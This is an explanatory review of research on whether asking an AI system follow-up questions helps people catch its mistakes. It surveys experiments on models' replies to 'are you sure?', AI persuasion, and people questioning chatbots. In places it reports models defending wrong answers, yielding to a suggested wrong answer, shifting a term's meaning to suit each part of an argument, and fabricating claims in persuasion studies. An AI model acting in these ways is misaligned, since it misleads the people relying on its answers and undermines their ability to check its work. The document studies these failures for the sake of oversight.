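With a divisor as small as 7, the verifier could list the remainders. For a very large divisor whose prime factors the verifier doesn't know, nobody has found a quick way for it to get the answer alone. The questions therefore let a weak verifier check an answer it couldn't work out itself.

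An interactive proof must have the completeness and soundness that Kirchner and colleagues wanted from their training game, though it allows a tiny chance of error. Soundness must hold whatever strategy the prover uses. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the prover, only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

Ordinary questioning lacks most of what makes this test work. The colour-blind man follows a fixed procedure, so he doesn't have to decide what to ask. He already knows the right reply to each question because he knows whether he swapped the balls, whereas people usually question an AI system because they don't know the answer. If the friend's claim is false, she can only guess, but an AI system can often write a fluent defence of a false claim.

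The rounds are also independent, because the man makes a new random choice each time. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" ten times does not give ten independent checks. Once the model has confirmed a wrong answer, that confirmation is part of the input for its next reply, and whatever caused the mistake is still there.

The man must also keep his swaps secret, because a friend who could see behind his back would pass the test even with two red balls. A recording of ten correct answers shouldn't convince anyone else either, since the two of them could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A reader who receives a colleague's chat with an AI system has a similar problem, because the colleague may have left out the questions that the system answered badly.

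Readers can sometimes recreate part of the test. Someone with the bathroom floor plan could count the eight tiles in the alcove, then ask the system how many tiles the alcove has without revealing the number. A correct reply is evidence that the system read that part of the plan correctly. If the system replied that there is no alcove, that would expose the error, which readers could not see from the five lines of correct arithmetic.

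### Asking about the right point

A reader can ask a useful question without knowing where the error is. For example, asking ChatGPT which facts it had used to count the grains of rice could have brought up the size of the Go board. If an argument produces intermediate results, the reader can also ask for the result halfway through and check it with a calculator. The error comes after that point if the result is right, and before it if the result is wrong. By repeating this check on the half that contains the error, the reader can find a single faulty step among about 1,000 with ten questions.

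Models also sometimes point to the weak spot themselves. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five language models 2,600 word problems that had no answer. One asked how many crayons Faye had if she arranged them in 16 rows with −6 crayons in each. Every model got more than half of these problems wrong, usually by giving a number. But the text around the wrong answers mentioned that something was amiss in between 42% of cases (for Microsoft's Phi-4) and 70% (for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5). A reader who noticed such a remark would know what to ask about. (The percentages are rough, since the software that looked for these remarks agreed with human labels only about 75% of the time.)

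The main objection is that the people who most need to ask questions often don't know what to ask. Most of those who accepted Theta's wrong answers had no questions. Halving an argument to find an error also works only if the reader can check the halfway results. A reader who can't, and who instead examines ten of 1,000 steps at random, has a 1% chance of including the faulty one. Even an expert may be sure that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the error.

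Questioning can also fail to expose an error because the meaning of a word shifts. Suppose an AI system claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the reader questions the first part, the system lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the reader questions the second, it lists 5 and 7. Both replies look fine on their own, but the total counts 5 twice.

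The reader can expose this error by asking whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the second part has only one prime. If it does, either the two parts overlap and the system can't just add their counts, or the first part has only two primes. The argument fails under either meaning, but a system that tracks which part the reader is questioning can use whichever meaning supports that part.

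Researchers who design debates between AI systems have proposed cross-examination to stop a debater from changing its definition of a term to suit the argument. One debater can question a copy of the other taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what was argued after that point, so it can't tailor its definition to it. If different copies give different definitions, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. If the definition stays the same, the questioner knows which part of the argument to attack.

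Someone using a chatbot can approximate this by pasting the explanation into several new chats and asking in each only what the ambiguous word means. If the definitions disagree, the reader knows where the argument needs to be more precise, though the answer may still be right, since honest writers use vague words too. The model may still be wrong even if the definitions agree. For example, a model that has learned the wrong number of squares on a Go board could repeat it in every chat. If the model replies that the question is too simplistic, the reader has no definitions to compare.

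### When the reply depends on the truth

A false claim conflicts with at least some truths, which a true claim never does. A system that defends a false claim through enough questions must therefore either contradict something true or admit the error. This is the best reason to expect replies defending false claims to differ from replies defending true ones. But the contradiction may involve facts the reader neither asks about nor knows, and until the questions reach it, the replies may be the same as they would be for a true claim.

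The formula for learning from an explanation also applies to a system's reply to a question. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time. When someone asks "are you sure?", it confirms 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Before the question, the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1. A confirmation multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, raising them to 3.56 to 1, a probability of 78%. A retraction multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, lowering them to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%.

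The table compares this with a question that asks the system for a supporting passage, which the reader then opens. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Reply | Frequency if the answer is right | Frequency if it is wrong | Chance that the answer is right after this reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Confirms the answer | 95% | 80% | 78% |
| "Are you sure?" | Retracts the answer | 5% | 20% | 43% |
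| "Which passage says so?" | Gives a passage that does | 90% | 20% | 93% |
| "Which passage says so?" | Fails to give one | 10% | 80% | 27% |

In 400 answers, 300 would be right and 100 wrong. A reader who accepted everything would judge 300 correctly. One who asked "are you sure?" each time and rejected every retracted answer would catch 20 wrong answers but also reject 15 right ones, for a total of 305 correct judgments. Asking for a passage would catch 80 wrong answers and reject 30 right ones, for 350 correct judgments. d′ would be about 0.8 for "are you sure?" and 2.1 for asking for a passage.

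Research on lie detection has found a similar difference between questions. The psychologist Timothy Levine and colleagues studied interviews with people who could have cheated at a trivia game. Generic probing did little to help observers tell cheats from honest players, but strategic questions, which the two groups were likely to answer differently, helped more. Cheats, however, know that they cheated and have to keep their answers consistent with the lie. A language model with a wrong number for the size of a Go board may have no lie to protect, so questions that work on liars may not work on it.

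### How models respond when someone questions their answer

Lachenmaier and colleagues also measured how models really respond to questions like "are you sure?" Besides the unsolvable problems, they used 2,511 ordinary word problems with known answers. After each answer, they continued the conversation in one of three ways:

- "Are you sure?"
- The same question with the model's own answer in it, asking whether the model was sure that this number was correct.
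- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

They chose 36 because it was a plausible size for an answer but never the right one. In linguistics, such questions are a way of initiating repair, which is how people in a conversation deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. Nobody had misunderstood anything in the solvable problems, so the questions there work as challenges to the answer.

The table gives the results for the solvable problems. The ranges cover the three follow-up questions.

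| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 seldom changed their answers. GPT-4o kept 72–73% of its wrong answers and Phi-4 kept 75–82%. When they did change a wrong answer, the new one was often wrong too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 57–59% of its wrong answers and replaced another 20–29% with new wrong ones. It made only about 50 mistakes on these problems, so its correction rate of 11.8–23.5% means six to twelve corrected answers.

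When asked "Are you sure?", DeepSeek's model corrected most of its wrong answers but gave up many more right ones. It started with about 2,400 right answers and 125 wrong ones. It corrected fewer than 90 of the wrong answers and gave up about 1,000 of the right ones. A reader who dropped an answer whenever the model did would have dropped a right answer about nine times in ten.

GPT-4o's replies were more useful to a reader, but still hard to use. It was about 40 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so a change was a serious warning. But so few of its first answers were wrong that between a third and a half of the answers it changed had been right. When it kept its answer, as it did almost every time, the odds that the answer was right rose by a factor of only about 1.4.

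Some of these figures may exaggerate how often models changed their minds. The models had to put their final answer in a special notation, and the software counted a reply without a correct answer in that notation as wrong. It could therefore have marked a model wrong for replying "Yes, I'm sure" without restating its right answer. The paper's appendix also reports much lower accuracy after the follow-up questions for DeepSeek's model and Mistral 7B than these figures imply. Scoring problems probably can't fully explain the large contrast between models that hardly ever changed a right answer and models that often did, but the exact numbers for DeepSeek's model and Mistral 7B are uncertain.

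Suggesting a wrong answer tested whether models would change their answers under pushback. On the solvable problems, GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the suggested 36, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Phi-4 kept at least 97% of their right answers. Mistral 7B gave up 37% of its right answers and replaced 79% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones.

The models were less consistent when a problem had no answer. After correctly saying that a problem had none, Phi-4 switched to a wrong response in no more than 3.6% of cases when the follow-up was neutral, but in 22.6% when the follow-up suggested 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 36 as its answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. It corrected between 34% and 46% of its wrong answers to such problems after the neutral questions, but only 13% after the misleading one. A reader who includes a guess in a question may therefore get that guess back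 as the system's answer, especially when the question can't be answered.

These follow-ups were scripted, and the questions were short arithmetic problems that models nearly always got right. All five models are at least a year old, and newer ones may respond differently. The variation among the five is also a problem, because "I was wrong" is strong evidence of an error from one model and very weak evidence from another, and few users would know which kind they were using. Lachenmaier and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and describe each model as unreliable in its own way.

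All three follow-ups also asked the model to judge its own answer, whereas a question about the alcove or a supporting passage would ask for new evidence. We can therefore learn little from the results about probing questions that lead the reader to something outside the conversation.

### Judging the reply

A reply may be easier to judge than the original explanation because the reader chose the question. At best, the question turns a claim the reader can't check into a smaller one they can. For example, someone who knows geography but not arithmetic can ask about the map, and someone who can divide can ask for the two numbers to divide.

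But each reply also gives the system another chance to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after a model tried to persuade them. In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word persuasive message by the model instead of talking with it. Conversation shifted opinions more than the message did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. On a 100-point scale, people moved by about 10 points after a conversation and about 7 after a message.

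The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to reply, because the conversations also took longer and gave people many more arguments. They lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words. The number of claims seems to matter a great deal. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most successful of eight persuasion strategies, and each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

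Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They found some evidence that the false claims were a side effect rather than the reason people were persuaded. When they told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims didn't noticeably reduce persuasion either, so this finding is little help to someone trying to find out whether a statement is true.

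*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

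The researchers then limited an AI system to replies of about the debaters' length and speed. Its average number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The conversations had almost as many turns as before, so the number of exchanges can't explain the drop. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects, but it suggests that much of the persuasive power of AI conversation comes from how much the system writes.

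Thirty-seven claims are also too many to check. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, which would leave about 23 seconds per claim even if the person spent no time typing. After each conversation, people rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, but these ratings had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

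This is the best evidence against the assumption that readers can judge a reply, but it comes from people who weren't trying to catch errors. They had signed up for a survey, they earned nothing for spotting a false claim, and the final question was about their political opinion, which can't be scored as right or wrong. People with a reason to check might do better. The AI systems were also being used to persuade people, which may not be true of an ordinary chatbot answering a factual question.

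If an explanation contains too many claims to check, a reader can ask for fewer. For example, a reader might be able to check the reply to "Give me the one fact that this depends on most" in a minute. Asking for the whole explanation again in more detail invites more claims, each of which may make the system seem more knowledgeable.

### Revising in the right direction

Someone who has asked a good question and understood the reply still has to change their mind by the right amount. People can change their minds in a conversation with an AI system. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which conversations with AI led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, which is the sort of correction that questioning should produce.

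However, they cite another study in which conversations with AI led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. In their own experiments too, people's opinions moved towards whichever position the system had been instructed to defend. We can conclude from this that people respond to arguments, but not that they respond more to good ones. When a reader questions a system about a wrong answer, the system usually defends that answer.

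People can also adjust their confidence in the right direction but by too much. In the invented case above, a confirmation should raise the reader's confidence only from 75% to 78%. A reader who becomes 95% sure will skip checks they would otherwise have made. This seems an easy mistake to make, since some participants in the small ChatGPT study became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

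A retraction is harder to handle because, in the same invented case, it leaves a 43% chance that the original answer was right. The reader shouldn't trust either that answer or its replacement without checking further. Treating every retraction as proof of error would mean rejecting three right answers for every four wrong ones. People may also fail to change their minds when they should, as Berger and colleagues found in their reanalysis.

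A change of mind may not last, either. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, people retained 36–42% of the shift in their opinions. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Corrections of factual errors may last longer than shifts in political opinion, but it is still sensible for a reader who finds an error to write down what was wrong.

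The colour-blind man avoids these problems because he decides, before he asks anything, that he will reject his friend's claim if she gives one wrong answer, however well she explains the slip. Readers can likewise decide, before they send a question, which reply would lead them to reject the answer. In the grains of rice example, it could be any number of squares that differs from the number in a photograph of a Go board.

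## Experiments in which people question one AI system

Several research teams have given people an AI system that makes mistakes, let them question it more or less as they liked, and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The results depend heavily on what the researchers compared the questioning with.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an early, encouraging result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They wanted to learn how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, so they looked for tasks on which a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert.

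One task used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from high-school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they needed help from the model, which had the story in its input. The model was an Anthropic chatbot far weaker than today's. In both tasks, participants could type anything to it and could reset the conversation, which cleared earlier messages from its input.

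| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, even when the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a second model picked the best attempt. They also scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY than they did without help.

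Bowman and colleagues suggest that people did well partly because of how they questioned the model. Participants learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and single facts before mentioning the question itself, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. For the stories, one participant's most reliable method was to ask for a quotation that contained the answer and check it against the text.

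These are sensible probing questions, and the last one gives the reader something to check outside the conversation. But the experiment didn't compare people who used them with people who didn't, and each task had only five participants. The researchers left out the best participant in each task for scoring so high without the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Including those scores would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. This order gave people more practice before they worked alone, so it probably didn't inflate the benefit of the model.

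Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the AI worked. Someone using a chatbot to answer a real question doesn't get this feedback.

The model also raised people's confidence. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The researchers then combined the four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions but was right on only 81% of them. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

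### More questions, fewer right answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the conversations from this experiment. On MMLU, longer conversations ended in right answers less often, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model was what helped. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong (p = 0.013). In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001). In both the experiment and the replication, people who sent more than one message were less often right, and so were people who reset the conversation. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no significant relation to accuracy in either.

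Recchia and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of the success on MMLU, which is that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise took the model's word for it. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They would get 57% right alone, as Bowman's participants did. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57% of the time on those questions, they get

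0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

or 75%, the same as the participants who used the model. They would do this without catching a single error.

The calculation favors this explanation, because a model probably does worse on questions that people don't know, and people are sometimes sure of wrong answers. The explanation also fits the QuALITY results less well, since the same calculation gives 72% but people achieved 77%. People could check quotations against the story, which may account for some of the difference.

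People probably send more messages about questions they find hard, so the relation between number of messages and accuracy doesn't show that questioning the AI does harm. Suppose someone sends one message about each easy question and gets 90% of them right. On hard questions they would get 40% right without help, but they send five messages about each and get 60% right. Their accuracy is lower after long conversations than after short ones, even though questioning the AI raises their accuracy on hard questions by 20 points.

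People don't always ask more about harder questions. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer MMLU questions with a chatbot. In pilot studies, they found that college mathematics was too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion. People may therefore send more messages as questions get harder, then fewer when they give up.

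Recchia's statistical tests also treat 399 conversations in the original data as independent, although only four people held them. To find out whether asking more questions helps, researchers would have to randomly assign how many questions each person may ask.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people could rarely rely on what they already knew. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People gave a probability for each answer, questioned a model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. They couldn't look anything up. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and recommended the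 methods that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

When the researchers put the questions to the model directly, it was right on exactly three of each person's four. (The paper names GPT-3.5 as the model in most places and GPT-4 in others. Both versions date from 2023.)

Participants got 55% of the questions right before the conversation and 71% after it. The 71% was significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly (p = 0.007). Financial incentives made no significant difference, although participants earned the bonus if their way of questioning helped another copy of the model, regardless of their own answers.

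The paper's figures can be used to estimate how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, a detection rate of 37.5%. The model was right in the other 576 cases, and people did not side with it in about 100 of those, a false alarm rate of about 18%. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, which means people could tell right from wrong to some extent, but they lost about 100 right answers and gained only 72.

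People who questioned the model moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly than when it was right. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at even odds and knew only that the model is right three times out of four should multiply those odds by 3 in both cases.

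Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer despite the model's original mistake:

- In 40, people drew contradictory information out of the model, combined what they learned from several questions, or both.
- In 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch.
- In 6, people learned nothing useful.
- The other 6 were mostly slips in which people seem to have entered the opposite of the answer they meant.

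By this count, questioning succeeded for 40 of the 192 wrong answers, about a fifth. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that questions can expose a model's errors, and the people asking them knew little about the subject. However, the researchers didn't sort the conversations about right answers this way. A model may also contradict itself after giving a right answer, and people may then reject that answer.

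Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or holds a consistent but false view.

### Reading both sides before asking

Before the conversation, a randomly chosen half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Recchia and colleagues expected this to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

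Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the other participants). But people who read both were right significantly more often when the model's direct answer was wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no corresponding drop in accuracy when the direct answer was right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result fits the weak evidence from Palod and colleagues that arguments on both sides help people judge an answer.

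The arguments may have worked partly by making people more cautious. People who had read them multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for those who hadn't. The arguments had no significant effect on how much further people moved towards right answers than wrong ones. People who had read both sides gave less accurate probabilities overall, perhaps because they were less willing to trust a model that was usually right.

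This experiment shows only what reading both sides adds to a conversation with the model. It can't show whether questioning was better than reading, because everyone could question the model.

### Checking an answer online

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues replaced the conversation with online research. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery and all the earlier subjects except medicine. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave a second probability, researched the question for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants could not question GPT-4, and the researchers told them not to use other chatbots.

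Half the participants also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, one problem was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 said that one option used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming. GPT-4's list began with a suggestion to look up the exact meanings of those two words.

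These lists help with one obstacle to questioning: readers may not know what to ask. Whenever GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one question on the list was likely to help a reader find the right answer. Even so, people with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%. In the first wave of the study, those with the list did significantly worse. Helpful questions were often a minority of those on a list, and experts thought only about 40% of all the questions were likely to help. People may have spent much of their 20 minutes on the others.

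Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. This happened even in the second wave, when people earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues think people took any fact that matched part of GPT-4's explanation as support for its conclusion. A wrong explanation usually contains many true statements, so a reader who checks its statements one by one may find no error, as in the bathroom calculation that leaves out the alcove.

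Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers recruited this group separately, and it is too small to show that seeing an answer first does harm. Its results do suggest that people gained little from combining GPT-4's answer with their own research.

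### Asking about a predictive model

Other researchers have studied conversation as a way to explain predictive models, using the kind of charts that Xuan and colleagues tested. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) They decided once, saw the model's recommendation and then decided again. The model was right 70% of the time.

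One group saw only the recommendation. A second could also open explanations on a dashboard, such as a chart of the most important facts about the applicant or the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing from set questions. A fourth used a version of this chatbot that also reminded them which facts they had based their first decision on. A fifth could type any question to a chatbot that used GPT-4.

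| What people had besides the recommendation | Average time | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 min | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with set questions | 52 min | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| The same, with reminders | 45 min | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 min | 48% | 11% | 63% |

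Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to give up a right answer when the model contradicted it. The GPT-4 chatbot had a significantly larger effect than the dashboard, but didn't differ significantly from the chatbots with set questions. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups, and every group was less accurate than the model alone. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent nearly three times as long on the study as people with only the recommendation.

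The percentages for keeping a right answer are imprecise because each person saw only three wrong recommendations. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan, so comparisons with it are less reliable than the others.

In He and colleagues' study, people's ratings of their own understanding of the model didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and the chatbots with set questions. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that conversation gave people a better understanding than the dashboard did. The researchers also compared the facts that people named as most important with those that most influenced the model. On this more objective test, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than everyone else who had explanations.

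He and colleagues suspect that the explanations, especially the conversational ones, created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand the model better than they do. Their data fit this idea, since people who rated their understanding and trust higher also tended to rely more on wrong recommendations. But people who trusted the model from the start would probably give high ratings and accept its advice even without this illusion.

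### Conversation or fixed written guidance

In He's experiment, people without a chatbot either clicked through a dashboard or had no explanation. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues came closer to comparing asking with reading in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026). They randomly gave people either a chatbot or a fixed set of written questions and answers on how to interpret a model's charts. The fixed text covered topics the chatbot could also explain, including questions people had asked in earlier tests.

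The model predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from the weather, season and time of day. The researchers had trained it on too little data, so it made systematic mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the true number of rentals after each. They could use the chatbot or the written guidance only during this practice. Afterwards they made new predictions and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

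| Measure | Chatbot | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model worked (20% by guessing) | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about where it went wrong (17% by guessing) | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in predicting rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of these differences was significant. Both groups predicted more accurately than the model, whose average error was 120.6, but this may be due more to common sense about cycling and the feedback during practice than to any help with the charts.

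Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary but say that a much larger sample probably wouldn't change them substantially, which seems too confident with only 42 participants. By a rough calculation from their statistical tests, the chatbot's effect on the score for locating errors could be anywhere from a 7-point drop to a 13-point gain. Its effect on the average prediction error could be anywhere from a reduction of 10 rentals to an increase of 15. That range is large, given that participants beat the model by 21 rentals.

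The researchers also observed that participants made only modest use of the available help. If few people ask questions, a chatbot can't help much, even if its replies are useful. A larger study could compare people who must ask a certain number of questions with people who must spend the same time reading.

The score for locating errors measures whether people know which conditions, such as a certain range of wind speeds, lead to bad predictions. Someone could learn that without being able to tell whether a particular prediction was wrong, so this score isn't a detection rate either.

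Xuan's chatbot outperformed charts alone, but the test measured how well people read charts. Both He and Kruschel cite a 2023 study by Slack and colleagues in which people answered questions about a predictive model better with a chatbot called TalkToModel than with a dashboard. Conversation may help people more with finding out what a model does than with catching its errors.

### Chats that people had to have

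Chang and colleagues studied ordinary question answering on a much larger scale, collecting 7,336 conversations about 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They had to send the chatbot at least one message about each of the nine questions, but could otherwise use it however they liked. They earned 10 cents for each right answer.

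In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone, but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone when it received the full question and wrote a free-text answer. In Bowman's study, by contrast, people with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. Llama 3.1 8B made more mistakes than GPT-4o, and adding a person didn't lower its accuracy in mathematics.

Chang and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. People introduce errors when they leave out part of a question or phrase it ambiguously, because the model then solves a different problem. They also correct errors when they notice faulty reasoning. A weaker model makes more errors for them to notice, so these corrections can offset the errors people introduce. This helps explain why the two models were 25 points apart when working alone but only 5 to 9 points apart when people used them.

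That gap was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they had to attempt the question first. A first attempt gives people an answer to compare with the model's, but the smaller gap alone doesn't show that attempting the question first made them better at catching errors.

A model's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of people's accuracy when using it. Across questions, the correlation between the two was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected about 0.9 if people had merely passed on the model's answers. People therefore affect accuracy a good deal, and they can lower it as well as raise it.

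The researchers randomly chose which questions people answered with a chatbot, so they can measure the effect of the chat as a whole. But they can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of reading the model's answer, because everyone who received an answer had to write a message first.

### Chats that people could skip

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people choose whether to check a chatbot's answers, as they can in daily life. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. People could message the chatbot, search the web, consult other chatbots or do none of these. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

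One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. A reader could expose this mistake by asking how many people one mosquito had killed.

People who had these tools still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, including how far they trusted chatbots in general, and less on the answer. Some checked everything, while others never saw a reason to. This suggests that people can't be relied on to save their questions for doubtful answers. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, so people's experience in the study may have influenced their ratings.

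People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search weren't. A second chatbot may help in much the same way as the resets that Bowman's participants used, because its conversation doesn't contain the first one's mistake. But people chose their own sources, and those who thought of asking another chatbot may have been better at such questions anyway. People who knew more about chatbots also did better when the chatbot was wrong.

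The researchers randomly gave half the participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm chatbot's prepared answers were reworded from the neutral ones and made the same claims. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often, even though a friendly tone only makes a conversation more pleasant and doesn't indicate whether an answer is true.

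Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues, which found that people judge information to be more credible in a conversation than in static text and are worse at noticing its inaccuracies.

### Which experiments tested the chance to ask

Only Kruschel and colleagues randomly assigned people either to question a chatbot or to read fixed text on the same topics, and the text explained charts. The experiment by He and colleagues randomized the form of the explanations, but even people with the dashboard could choose what to see. Recchia and colleagues let everyone ask questions in one experiment and nobody in the other. Chang and colleagues made everyone ask questions, while Yazan and colleagues only observed who asked them. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared a conversation with a written message but measured changes in opinion.

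None of these experiments randomly assigned people either to read an LLM's explanation of its answer or to question the LLM about it, and then measured how many right and wrong answers each group rejected. There is fairly good evidence that people with a chatbot often do worse than the model alone, but much less evidence on whether they would have done better or worse by reading without asking questions.

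| Study | Design and kind of interaction | Comparison | Sample | Result | Did it randomize the chance to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Free chat about exam questions and stories | People with the model, people alone, model alone | 10 people, 8 analysed | People with the model beat both | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, reanalysis | Logs of Bowman's chats | Longer and shorter chats | About 400 chats per task in each of two data sets | Longer chats less often right on MMLU, no relation on QuALITY | No, it observed who asked more |
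| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Free chat about law, medicine and Lojban | With or without arguments for both answers | 192 | 71% right, against 75% for the model; arguments helped when the model was wrong | No, everyone could ask |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Static explanation, then online research | With or without suggested questions to research | 106, plus 10 without AI | No benefit from the suggestions; confidence rose even in wrong answers | No, nobody could ask |
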